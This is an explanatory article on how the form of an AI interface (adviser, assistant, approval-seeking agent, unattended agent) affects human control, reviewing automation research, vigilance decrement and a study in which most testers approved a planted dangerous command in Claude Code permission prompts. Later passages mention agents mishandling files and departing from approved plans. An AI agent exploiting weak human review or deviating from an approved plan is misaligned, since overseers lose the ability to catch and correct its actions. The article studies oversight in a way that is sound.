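# How the form of an AI interface affects whether people stay in control

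## What does staying in control require, and what forms can an AI interface take?

An AI interface is everything through which a person gives an AI system work, sees what it is doing and corrects it, such as a chat window, a permission dialog, a voice or a robot's body. The same system can have very different interfaces. A language model that can read email, search files and make payments may offer an opinion only when someone asks for one, or it may run all night and leave a log. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. A highly capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

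Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Long before language models, its researchers examined what happens to people when a machine takes over part of their work, first in submersibles, aircraft and chemical plants.

### Three senses of control

Formal control is the authority to approve, change or stop what a system does. Effective control is the ability to notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time. Felt control is a person's impression of being in charge, which psychologists study as the sense of agency. A manager who signs forty payment runs a day without reading them has formal control but almost no effective control, and may still feel in charge.

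European law provides for the first kind, which is meant to lead to the second. The AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as machinery. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online guide to the provision, adds that overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, but this does not settle when oversight counts as effective.

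Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and pick that action), self-control (the attention and freedom to carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to carry it out). They also warn of "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or objecting in a workplace that disregards the overseer's objections by default. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. That result is what matters in the end, but it is hard to assess where failures are rare, since a useless overseer and an excellent one may both have a clean record for years. The four conditions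 have the advantage that someone can check them beforehand.

Staying in control also depends on timing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states that a person in the loop does not provide meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the change that matters. Gaube and colleagues describe the result of such arrangements as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

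Effective control requires three capacities. Vigilance is sustained attention to a task in which important events are rare. Retained skill is the knowledge and practice a person needs to judge the machine's work and to do the job without it. The ability to intervene is having a working means to change the outcome and enough time to use it. If one capacity is missing, the other two are not enough. For example, an attentive expert can do nothing if the only control is a button that doesn't work. This list leaves out fitting intentions because they depend more on employers and incentives than on the interface.

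### Degree of automation, transparency and embodiment

AI interfaces differ in automation, transparency and embodiment. Automation is how much of the task the machine does. Transparency is what the interface shows of the system's actions, reasons, uncertainty and plans. Embodiment is the form in which the system appears to the user, which may be plain text, a voice, a character, a robot or a wearable device.

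Degree of automation has the longest history. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, is the source of a ten-level scale still in use. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at 3 it narrows them, and at 4 it suggests one. At 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and reports less and less, and at 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The scale mixes degree of automation with how much the person is told, since levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards.

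A single ladder also forces a whole task onto one number. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate a little or a lot:

- acquiring information,
- analysing it,
- selecting a decision,
- carrying out the action.

A hospital monitor may gather every measurement automatically without making any decisions, while an autopilot may execute a course that a pilot chose. Automation therefore increases both by reaching later stages and by going further within a stage. The model assumes that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents an earlier taxonomy that separates generating options from selecting among them. This distinction is useful for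 language models because a system that drafts a single reply has already ruled out the alternatives, even if a person makes the final choice.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US scientific academies, reports the complaint that levels of automation lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that levels can shift during a task and that designers have to decide who does what anyway. For AI agents, the complaint has some force against the single ladder, because one agent may read files freely, ask before it sends an email and have no access to the bank, all within ten minutes. The four stages can describe these differences, which a single number can't capture.

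Agent researchers have nonetheless continued to create level-based scales, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the current ones back through the levels of driving automation to the undersea scale. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale alongside an older one that names the AI's role. In the older scale, "consultant" means an AI that helps when a person calls on it, while for Feng and colleagues it means a person whom a largely self-directed agent consults.

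### One disputed invoice, five forms

Most AI interfaces take one of five forms: an adviser, an assistant that works alongside the person, an agent that asks for approval, an agent that works unattended, and self-extension, in which a person experiences the machine's capability as part of their own body or mind.

Suppose a supplier bills a company €4,800 for 120 chairs at €40 each. The delivery note on file records only 100 chairs, which would cost €4,000, and the supplier has written again to insist on the full sum. An accounts clerk has to go through the four stages in order: collect the papers, work out what the company owes, decide whether to pay, refuse or settle, and then send a reply and release the money. The supplier is right, because the other 20 chairs went to the company's second site, but a caretaker there signed for them on paper and the digital file has no record of it.

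When the AI is an adviser, the clerk finds the papers, pastes them into a chat window and asks what the company owes. The AI answers €4,000 and gives reasons. The clerk sees the documents as well as the answer, and decides everything, including whether to ask. Nothing has happened outside the chat, so there is nothing to undo. A clerk who remembers the second site, or who thinks of ringing the caretaker, stops the error at this point.

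An assistant that works alongside the clerk runs inside the mail and accounting programs. It fetches the order, marks the mismatch and drafts a reply while the clerk reads the contract. The clerk can watch the draft being written, rewrite it or take over at any point, and decides the sum, the wording and when to send it. Everything can be undone until the reply is sent. However, the clerk may no longer see which folders the assistant opened and which it didn't.

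An agent that asks for approval is given the whole dispute to handle. It reads the file, settles on €4,000, writes the refusal of the rest and prepares the payment. It then stops at an approval prompt, a request that a person allow a specific action before the agent takes it. The clerk sees a summary and two buttons, and now decides only whether the agent's answer is acceptable instead of working out what is owed. Feng and colleagues point to the same narrowing when they contrast an agent that asks its user what a report should contain with one that picks a format and asks for confirmation. If the clerk declines, nothing is sent or paid. After approval, the letter has gone and the bank may not return the money, although in this case the clerk can still pay the missing €800 and apologise.

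An unattended agent works from rules that the clerk set weeks ago, for instance to settle any difference under €1,000 according to the delivery note. Overnight it pays €4,000, refuses the remainder, closes the dispute and marks the supplier as one that overbills, which will affect how it handles the next invoice. The clerk sees a line about this in a log, if there is time to read it. The clerk set the rules but made no decision about this case. The clerk can switch the agent off, correct the supplier's record and pay the rest, but cannot unsend the refusal. *Beyond Levels of Automation* would describe such a clerk as "on the loop", setting goals and limits from above while keeping the authority to change them, rather than "in the loop", making the decisions as they arise. The observer described by Feng and colleagues has less control than this clerk, with only activity logs and an emergency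 off-switch.

Self-extension falls outside this ladder. An earpiece, or a writing tool trained on the clerk's own letters, might supply the figure and the phrasing as the clerk composes the reply, so smoothly that €4,000 feels like something the clerk worked out. The machine may do no more than the adviser did, and the clerk still formally decides every word and can delete any of them before sending. But the clerk sees no separate suggestion, and so has less occasion to ask whether it is any good. The five user roles describe who does the work, so they don't cover self-extension, which concerns whose work it seems to be.

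In four of the five forms, nothing leaves the company unless the clerk sends or approves it, so formal control over this letter is nearly the same in all four. The chance that anyone rings the caretaker probably varies more between them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why that chance falls. It is about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of the expected result.

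The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Machines fail mostly in unusual conditions, so operators no longer handle the routine cases, only the difficult ones.

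Automating routine cases also takes away the operator's practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge suffers too, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. Taking over calls for an operator who is more skilled and less burdened than average, but automation tends to leave operators less skilled and more burdened. Bainbridge also noticed a difference between generations. Early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and their successors would never have had those skills.

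Monitoring a machine is not enough to stay in control of it. Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the machine because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asked the operator to check its decisions. The operator can judge at most whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training people.

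How far this carries over to an office depends partly on speed. An operator facing an unstable process has seconds or minutes, and Bainbridge acknowledges that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The clerk has days, at least until an agent sends the letter. But loss of practice can matter even without time pressure. A clerk who has not reconciled an invoice by hand for two years may not think of the second site, however long the deadline.

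Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the irony applies fully to AI agents. The user must both get the task done and supervise the agent doing it. They object that ladders of user roles hide the mental work in each role. An "approver", for example, needs expert judgement of each step and a grasp of the plan around it, although the label makes the job sound light. To the reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. That answer is persuasive for agents that act, but weaker for advisers, which are much closer to a search engine.

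### Out of the loop

Bainbridge observed that operators on manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Human-factors researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For the clerk, it means knowing that the supplier has written twice, seeing that the dispute is about 20 chairs, and expecting deliveries to stop if the company refuses.

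A person is out of the loop when they have lost that awareness because a machine is doing the work. The National Academies give three causes: failures of monitoring, vigilance and trust; poor feedback from an opaque system; and the lower engagement that comes with more automation. These causes relate to different features of the interface. Better displays may fix poor feedback but do little for low engagement, since a display helps only someone who is looking at it. Experiments can test whether people who are out of the loop perform worse when they take over.

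Two habits make the condition worse, and writers often confuse them. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A clerk who stops opening the delivery notes because the agent has been right for months is complacent if the agent still errs often enough to justify a look. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition of it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". A clerk shows automation bias by reading in the supplier's letter that 20 chairs went to the second site and still approving €4,000 because the agent proposed it.

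## Does more automation make people worse at taking over when it fails?

If Bainbridge is right, the more of a task a machine does, the worse people will be at taking over when it fails. Researchers test this by automating part of a task, letting people work with the automation for a while, and then making it fail. They then measure how quickly and accurately people do the task themselves, which they call return-to-manual performance.

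Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* predicts that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. The paper calls this the "automation conundrum". Reliability matters mainly because it leads to lapses of attention. The experiments on degree of automation test the other part of the prediction, the effect of how much the machine does.

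### Two early experiments

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that reasons from stored knowledge. The five conditions ranged from deciding alone, through approving or vetoing the system's choice, to full automation. Then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route doesn't have to compare the alternatives, so they can take in much less of the map than someone working out the route themselves.

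The experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* suggested a more complicated answer. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give a fuller account of what appears to be the same study. Thirty students watched coloured boxes drift towards the centre of a display and had to eliminate them before they reached it. The boxes moved at different speeds and there were always too many to catch, so the students needed a strategy. Ten conditions divided four jobs between person and computer in different ways: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the program switched off the automation at three random times, for a minute each time. In the other two, it froze the display while students answered questions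 about what was happening.

While the automation worked, people gained most from having the computer carry out their actions. Under "batch processing", in which the person chose the targets and queued them for the computer to eliminate, they dealt with considerably more targets than they did by hand. But when the automation failed, they recovered worst from this condition and from "automated decision making", in which the computer also chose the targets. Kaber and Endsley argue that queuing work in advance directs attention to future targets, so people are slow to notice that the computer has stopped dealing with the current ones.

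Batch processing is only the third of the ten levels, so these results do not show that takeover gets steadily worse as automation increases. Awareness does not explain them either. People understood the state of the task better when the computer did the selecting, probably because they had more time to look at the display. Automated decision making was one such level, and people there understood the task relatively well but still recovered badly. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* concludes more narrowly that removing people from carrying out a task harms recovery if the automation fails.

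### The lumberjack effect

One experiment with thirty people and ten conditions can't settle much, and others gave different answers. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis, co-written by three of them, that covered 18 experiments. (DOA is degree of automation.) The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but does more damage when it fails.

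Few of the original experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation, both across and within the four stages, with fully manual work lowest. They then ranked the same conditions by outcome, treating two as tied unless their difference was statistically significant. To measure the correlation between the two rankings, they computed Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of conditions. It is +1 if the more automated condition always has the higher outcome and −1 if it always has the lower. If an experiment compares three degrees of automation and only the highest does significantly better than the others, the more automated condition does better in two pairs and the third pair is tied, so tau is about 0.82.

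| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence is by far the strongest for routine performance. That result is also the least surprising, since companies are unlikely to buy automation that makes normal work worse. Five of the nine experiments on failure found that more automation made people worse at taking over. Of the eleven experiments on awareness, five found that more automation reduced it, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Workload fell in six experiments and rose in two.

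These figures measure how consistently outcomes follow the degree of automation, not the size of the effect. A tau of −0.34 could go with a delay of half a second or half an hour. Some experiments also had no direct test of awareness, so the meta-analysis counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs that people had lost it. The awareness figure is therefore hard to use as independent evidence that lost awareness causes such errors.

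Automation can also help people with the parts of a job they still do by hand. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots did a simulated flight that involved tracking, monitoring and finding targets. The computer could help only with targeting. It either did all of it or left the pilot the final decision to release the weapon, much as an agent with an approval prompt would. The pilots always did the tracking by hand, and their tracking errors were larger when they also had to do the targeting by hand. A company that gives up automation to keep people able to take over can therefore lose this benefit.

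### The boundary between informing and deciding

The meta-analysis's most useful claim for designers is that the trade-off between routine performance and performance after failure is much sharper when automation moves from gathering or analysing information to selecting or carrying out actions. In the six experiments that compared the two, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after failure. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions helps people keep the situation in mind, and they lose that benefit when the automation chooses for them.

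In the invoice dispute, the boundary lies between the assistant that flags the 20-chair mismatch and the agent that decides on €4,000. An approval prompt comes after that boundary because the agent has already chosen the amount.

The −0.90 correlation is less certain than it looks. The analysts looked for this pattern after seeing the main results, and only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis with a little support. The same analysis casts doubt on the common advice to choose a medium level of automation, which goes back to Endsley and Kiris, because it found no level up to which the benefits come without drawbacks. The analysts advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeover is a serious concern.

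### A larger test in simulated air traffic control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sides of this boundary in a study of 204 students. The students accepted aircraft into a sector of airspace, handed them off as they left, and watched for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The three half-hour sessions included a total of 30 conflicts and 18 near misses, in which two aircraft would pass close by without breaking the separation rules.

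For half the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including near misses. The student had to judge which pairs would really conflict and then separate them. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher, and recorded this in a log. Both versions handled the same 24 of 30 conflicts correctly (80% reliability) and missed the other six. When the automation failed, there was no warning, and the display still showed it as active.

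Students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than students with highlighting to deal with conflicts the automation missed, a moderate difference by the usual conventions (d = 0.46). They were not significantly less likely to catch these conflicts (p = 0.14), but this does not show that the two groups were equally accurate. The students with highlighting more often tried to separate aircraft that were not in conflict (d = 0.63).

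The false alarms suggest a second reason for the difference in speed. People who spend ninety minutes deciding which highlighted pairs to separate may become more willing to act when in doubt, which would make them faster on real conflicts but also more often wrong. If so, the 12-second difference partly reflects a lower threshold for stepping in, as well as a better grasp of the traffic. The experiment can't separate the two because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. They also didn't measure routine conflict detection, so they tested only the part of the lumberjack effect that concerns worse performance when automation fails.

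Twelve seconds is a very long time for a driver who has to take over steering from the car, but it hardly matters to the clerk, whose problem is more likely to be not noticing the error at all. The experiment found no clear difference in whether people noticed the error.

Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether a person's state predicts a poor takeover. Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Students were 1.75 times less likely to catch the next conflict the automation missed for each point their workload rose above their own average, and 1.40 times less likely for each point of fatigue above average. They were 1.36 times more likely to catch it for each point their trust rose above average. None of these relationships differed detectably between the two kinds of automation.

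Several of these findings conflict with an earlier experiment by the same group, which tested the same conflict-resolving automation with 102 students. In that experiment, each one-point rise in trust slowed takeover by almost 10 seconds among students who already trusted the automation more than most. A rise in fatigue made the least tired students about 5 seconds faster, and workload made no difference. In the matching half of the new experiment, neither the trust nor the fatigue result appeared again, and workload did matter. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the new students reported more fatigue and a higher workload, which may explain some of the differences. They also suggest that growing trust can mean that a person has learned to predict what the automation will do, which would help them catch its mistakes. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the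 result.

### Do professionals show the same trade-off?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have long studied automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that any of this applies to skilled people in real jobs. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Those four offer little support for the lumberjack effect. Airline pilots did better in routine work with more automation, but military personnel routing uncrewed aircraft did worse. For air traffic controllers, the amount of automation had no relation to any of the six measures the meta-analysis used.

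This is a fair criticism of how far the meta-analysis generalised, but it does not show that professionals are unaffected. Under the ranking method, a zero means only that an experiment found no significant difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one.

Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence is a simulator experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, with varying degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, situation awareness rose with more automation. Workload and the crews' performance when something failed did not change as expected. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work.

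Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most damaging is that the failure was in a plant valve, while the procedure system kept working properly. A working assistant might well help a crew with a stuck valve, and better assistance might help more. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or gives wrong instructions, so this objection seems right.

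They also criticised the measure of awareness. Operators had to say how important various plant parameters were at a given moment, but not what state those parameters were in. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from before this exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure on the ground that it responds to differences between scenarios. This shows that it measures something that changes during the work, but that may not be knowledge of the plant's current state, which an operator needs to take over.

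The remaining objections concern missing or neglected data. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off even if there was one. With eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, it may also have been too small to detect differences in failure performance. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties did change with the degree of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The slides report this result (F(3,63) = 5.12) and mark it as support for the effect, but Wickens and colleagues complain that the published article gave it too little weight. Self-reports are weak evidence about performance, but these operators were rating the very problem in dispute.

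Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They accused their critics of misrepresenting them on one point, did not soften their sceptical conclusion, and continued to warn designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. That warning can stand even if the nuclear experiment was a poor test, because a lack of good evidence against the effect in professionals is not evidence for it.

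Other nuclear studies do not settle the question. The slides describe a 2002 experiment in a French simulator in which more automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance when the automation failed. But the participants worked alone, did not have to use the procedure system, and were mostly engineers, although the slides' summary table lists them as licensed operators. In a 2009 experiment, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records and found 17 probable cases of crews falling out of the loop, but after experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures gave good performance and a lower mental workload but reduced operators' situation awareness.

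The two sides' findings can both be true because they mostly concern different events. The laboratory experiments show that students who have practised a task for an hour or so often take over more slowly when the automation itself stops working. The main nuclear experiment suggests that trained crews handle a fault in the plant no worse when their procedures are automated. An AI agent could put its user in either position. If it overlooks a paper delivery note, the agent itself has failed, as the automation did for Griffiths's students. If the supplier goes bankrupt while the agent is working properly, the clerk is closer to the crew with the stuck valve. There is too little evidence on professionals facing a failure of the automation itself to say how much worse they take over, or whether training removes the effect.

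More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the degree of automation in real work may not be measurable. They tried to classify six realistic plant scenarios from the recorded activity of controllers, interlocks and other automatic devices, but could justify almost any ranking depending on how they combined the counts and durations. They also quote a report by an aviation working group, which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions on and off in different combinations. This adds to the case against ranking automation on a single scale, but it is a weaker objection to an experiment like that of Griffiths and colleagues, where one version of the automation highlights a conflict and the other resolves it.

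### Adaptive automation

Under adaptive automation, the system takes on more of the task when people need help and gives some of it back when they need to be involved. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) write that intermediate levels of automation are meant to keep people involved so that they stay aware of the situation, while adaptive automation is meant to manage their workload over time.

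The system needs a signal for when to change. It can monitor the person's performance, but then it responds only after performance has dropped. Heart rate and other bodily measures might give an earlier warning, although Griffiths and colleagues note that they are not necessarily reliable indicators of a person's mental state. Asking people how they feel is more direct, so Griffiths and colleagues tried it, but few workplaces could interrupt work every three minutes for a questionnaire.

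Parasuraman (2009) reports a comparison of two kinds of automated help for people supervising several uncrewed vehicles at once. Adaptive help came on only when someone's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold, while static help did not depend on how the person was doing. Both improved change detection and situation awareness and lowered workload compared with working by hand, and adaptive help did better than static help on change detection and workload. So help that arrives when a person is struggling can be better than constant help, at least while the help works. We can't tell from these measures whether people also take over better when it fails.

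A person's workload can also stay raised for a while after control passes between human and machine, so a system that switches often might add to the workload it is supposed to manage.

The results of Griffiths and colleagues show why a good switching rule is hard to write. Their students missed more failures when their workload rose above its usual level. A system that responded by resolving more conflicts itself would relieve them, but would probably also slow their response if it then missed one. Handing conflicts back would keep them involved but add work when they already had too much. The rule would also need a reliable sign of whether overload or a slow takeover was the greater danger, and the signs that predicted a poor takeover differed between two experiments with the same task and the same kind of student.

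## How well do people notice rare failures in a system that is usually right?

People can take over from a machine only if they notice that something has gone wrong. In a study by Griffiths and colleagues, students working with simulated air traffic encountered six automation failures in ninety minutes, so failure was a normal part of the session. By contrast, a clerk whose AI agent pays invoices may encounter one serious error in several months, among thousands of correct payments.

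### Why attention lapses

The longer people watch for infrequent, unpredictable signals, the worse they become at spotting them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have found it in people who look for computer intrusions, supervise semi-automated trains and monitor industrial plants. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews this research, which supports Bainbridge's view that nobody can pay attention for long to a display that rarely changes.

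Rare signals are hard to spot even for someone who has just started watching. In a laboratory task that Gouraud and colleagues describe, people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more common. A clerk who has seen two thousand correct payments expects the next one to be correct, and a quick look usually seems to confirm it.

Complacency leads operators to look at the raw information less often when automation handles a task, and to turn to their other work instead. Their attention can also leave the work altogether. In one simulator study, pilots flew the approach to landing while researchers asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. Their minds wandered more under higher automation when they weren't interacting with the system. The automation had freed time for planning the rest of the flight, but the pilots tended to think about unrelated things. Gouraud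 and colleagues suspect that complacency comes first and frees attention for wandering, though they accept that wandering could come first.

An analysis of reports to NASA's aviation safety database found that 77% of incidents in which over-reliance on automation was suspected involved a probable failure of vigilance. This figure is less informative than it looks because an analyst who suspects over-reliance has probably already seen signs that nobody was monitoring the automation.

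The right remedy depends on why people miss failures. A break should help someone who has watched for too long, but it won't help a clerk who is rested and has never seen the agent make a mistake.

### Steady automation and competing work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experiment to show that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. People had to catch any malfunctions the automation missed. In one condition, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. In the other, that share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

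After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Some of the constant automation had low reliability throughout, which suggests that consistent performance can make people less watchful even when the machine isn't especially good.

When people only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied, so tiredness alone is a poor explanation for the lapses. The people who missed failures had other work competing for their attention, as do most people who use AI agents, since the purpose of an agent is to free them for other work. Real systems also fail far less often than the one in this experiment, so their operators get fewer reminders that failure is possible. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail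 once in ten million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of any failure.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for its user. In manual mode, it asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Nearly all these requests are harmless, so answering them resembles watching for a rare signal.

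Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct test of how well people notice rare failures. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

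Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition seems to have made people worse at catching it, but about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

With so many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way, but it is much harder to know how far the result applies to ordinary work. The testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester saw one planted command, so the experiment measured what share of people caught it, but can't show how often any one person would miss such commands or whether people become more careful after a mistake. The command was also meant to be obvious, and people would presumably catch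 fewer subtle ones.

The decline from 17% to 5% compares testers who saw the dangerous command after answering different numbers of prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned those numbers at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the study measures how often they caught the dangerous command but not how well they distinguished it from harmless ones.

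Anthropic also had an interest in this result, which it published while announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts. A poor human score supports that decision. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people stop paying attention when they must click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the planted commands.

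*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a short script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The reports only cover failures, so they don't show how often people catch a bad command, but they do suggest that even an attentive reader couldn't spot the problem from some prompts.

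### What a low catch rate means over a year

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a figure of 93% for March. Neither figure shows that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%.

Suppose a small company's developers answer 50,000 prompts a year (200 on each of 250 working days), and one in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. If they catch 13.6% of these 50 commands, they stop about seven and let about 43 through. They would let 41 or 42 through at the early-session catch rate of 17%, and 47 or 48 at the late-session rate of 5%.

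If the developers also refuse 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they refuse 1,500 a year, and only about seven of those refusals stop a dangerous command. The number of refusals is therefore almost useless as a measure of safety, even though the developers might feel that they are exercising plenty of control. In a sense they are, since they may have good reasons for refusing harmless commands.

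Careful review also takes a lot of time. At 30 seconds each, 50,000 prompts take about 417 hours to review, which is more than eight hours for every dangerous command. Whether that time is well spent depends on the harm it prevents. A day's work is worthwhile if it saves a customer database, but not if it saves a scratch file that the agent can recreate in a minute. Some of what looks like complacency may therefore be a reasonable response to prompts that require the same attention whatever is at risk.

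### Approving a plan or a single action

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more, and it may be right. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, counts plans among the most informative things users see, while most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. In the invoice dispute, a plan to "compare the bill with the digital delivery note and pay for what arrived" might remind the clerk that the second site signs on paper, while a request to pay €4,000 probably wouldn't.

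But the gap could appear even if users read plans and commands equally carefully, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and a plan has 16 steps. If the objections are independent, the chance that the user objects to at least one step is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Real plans vary in length and their steps are related, so the match with Anthropic's figure is partly luck, but a gap of this size can arise without any extra scrutiny.

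Rejecting a plan may also mean something different from rejecting a prompt. A user can send back a safe plan to ask for another design, and loses little by doing so before work has begun. People who ask for plans may also be more particular than those who don't. To compare scrutiny, an experimenter would have to plant the same dangerous step in some people's plans and other people's prompts, then count how many in each group catch it.

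An agent also may not follow a plan that a person has approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. People can catch a bad approach when they review the plan, but they need a later check to notice if the agent departs from it.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

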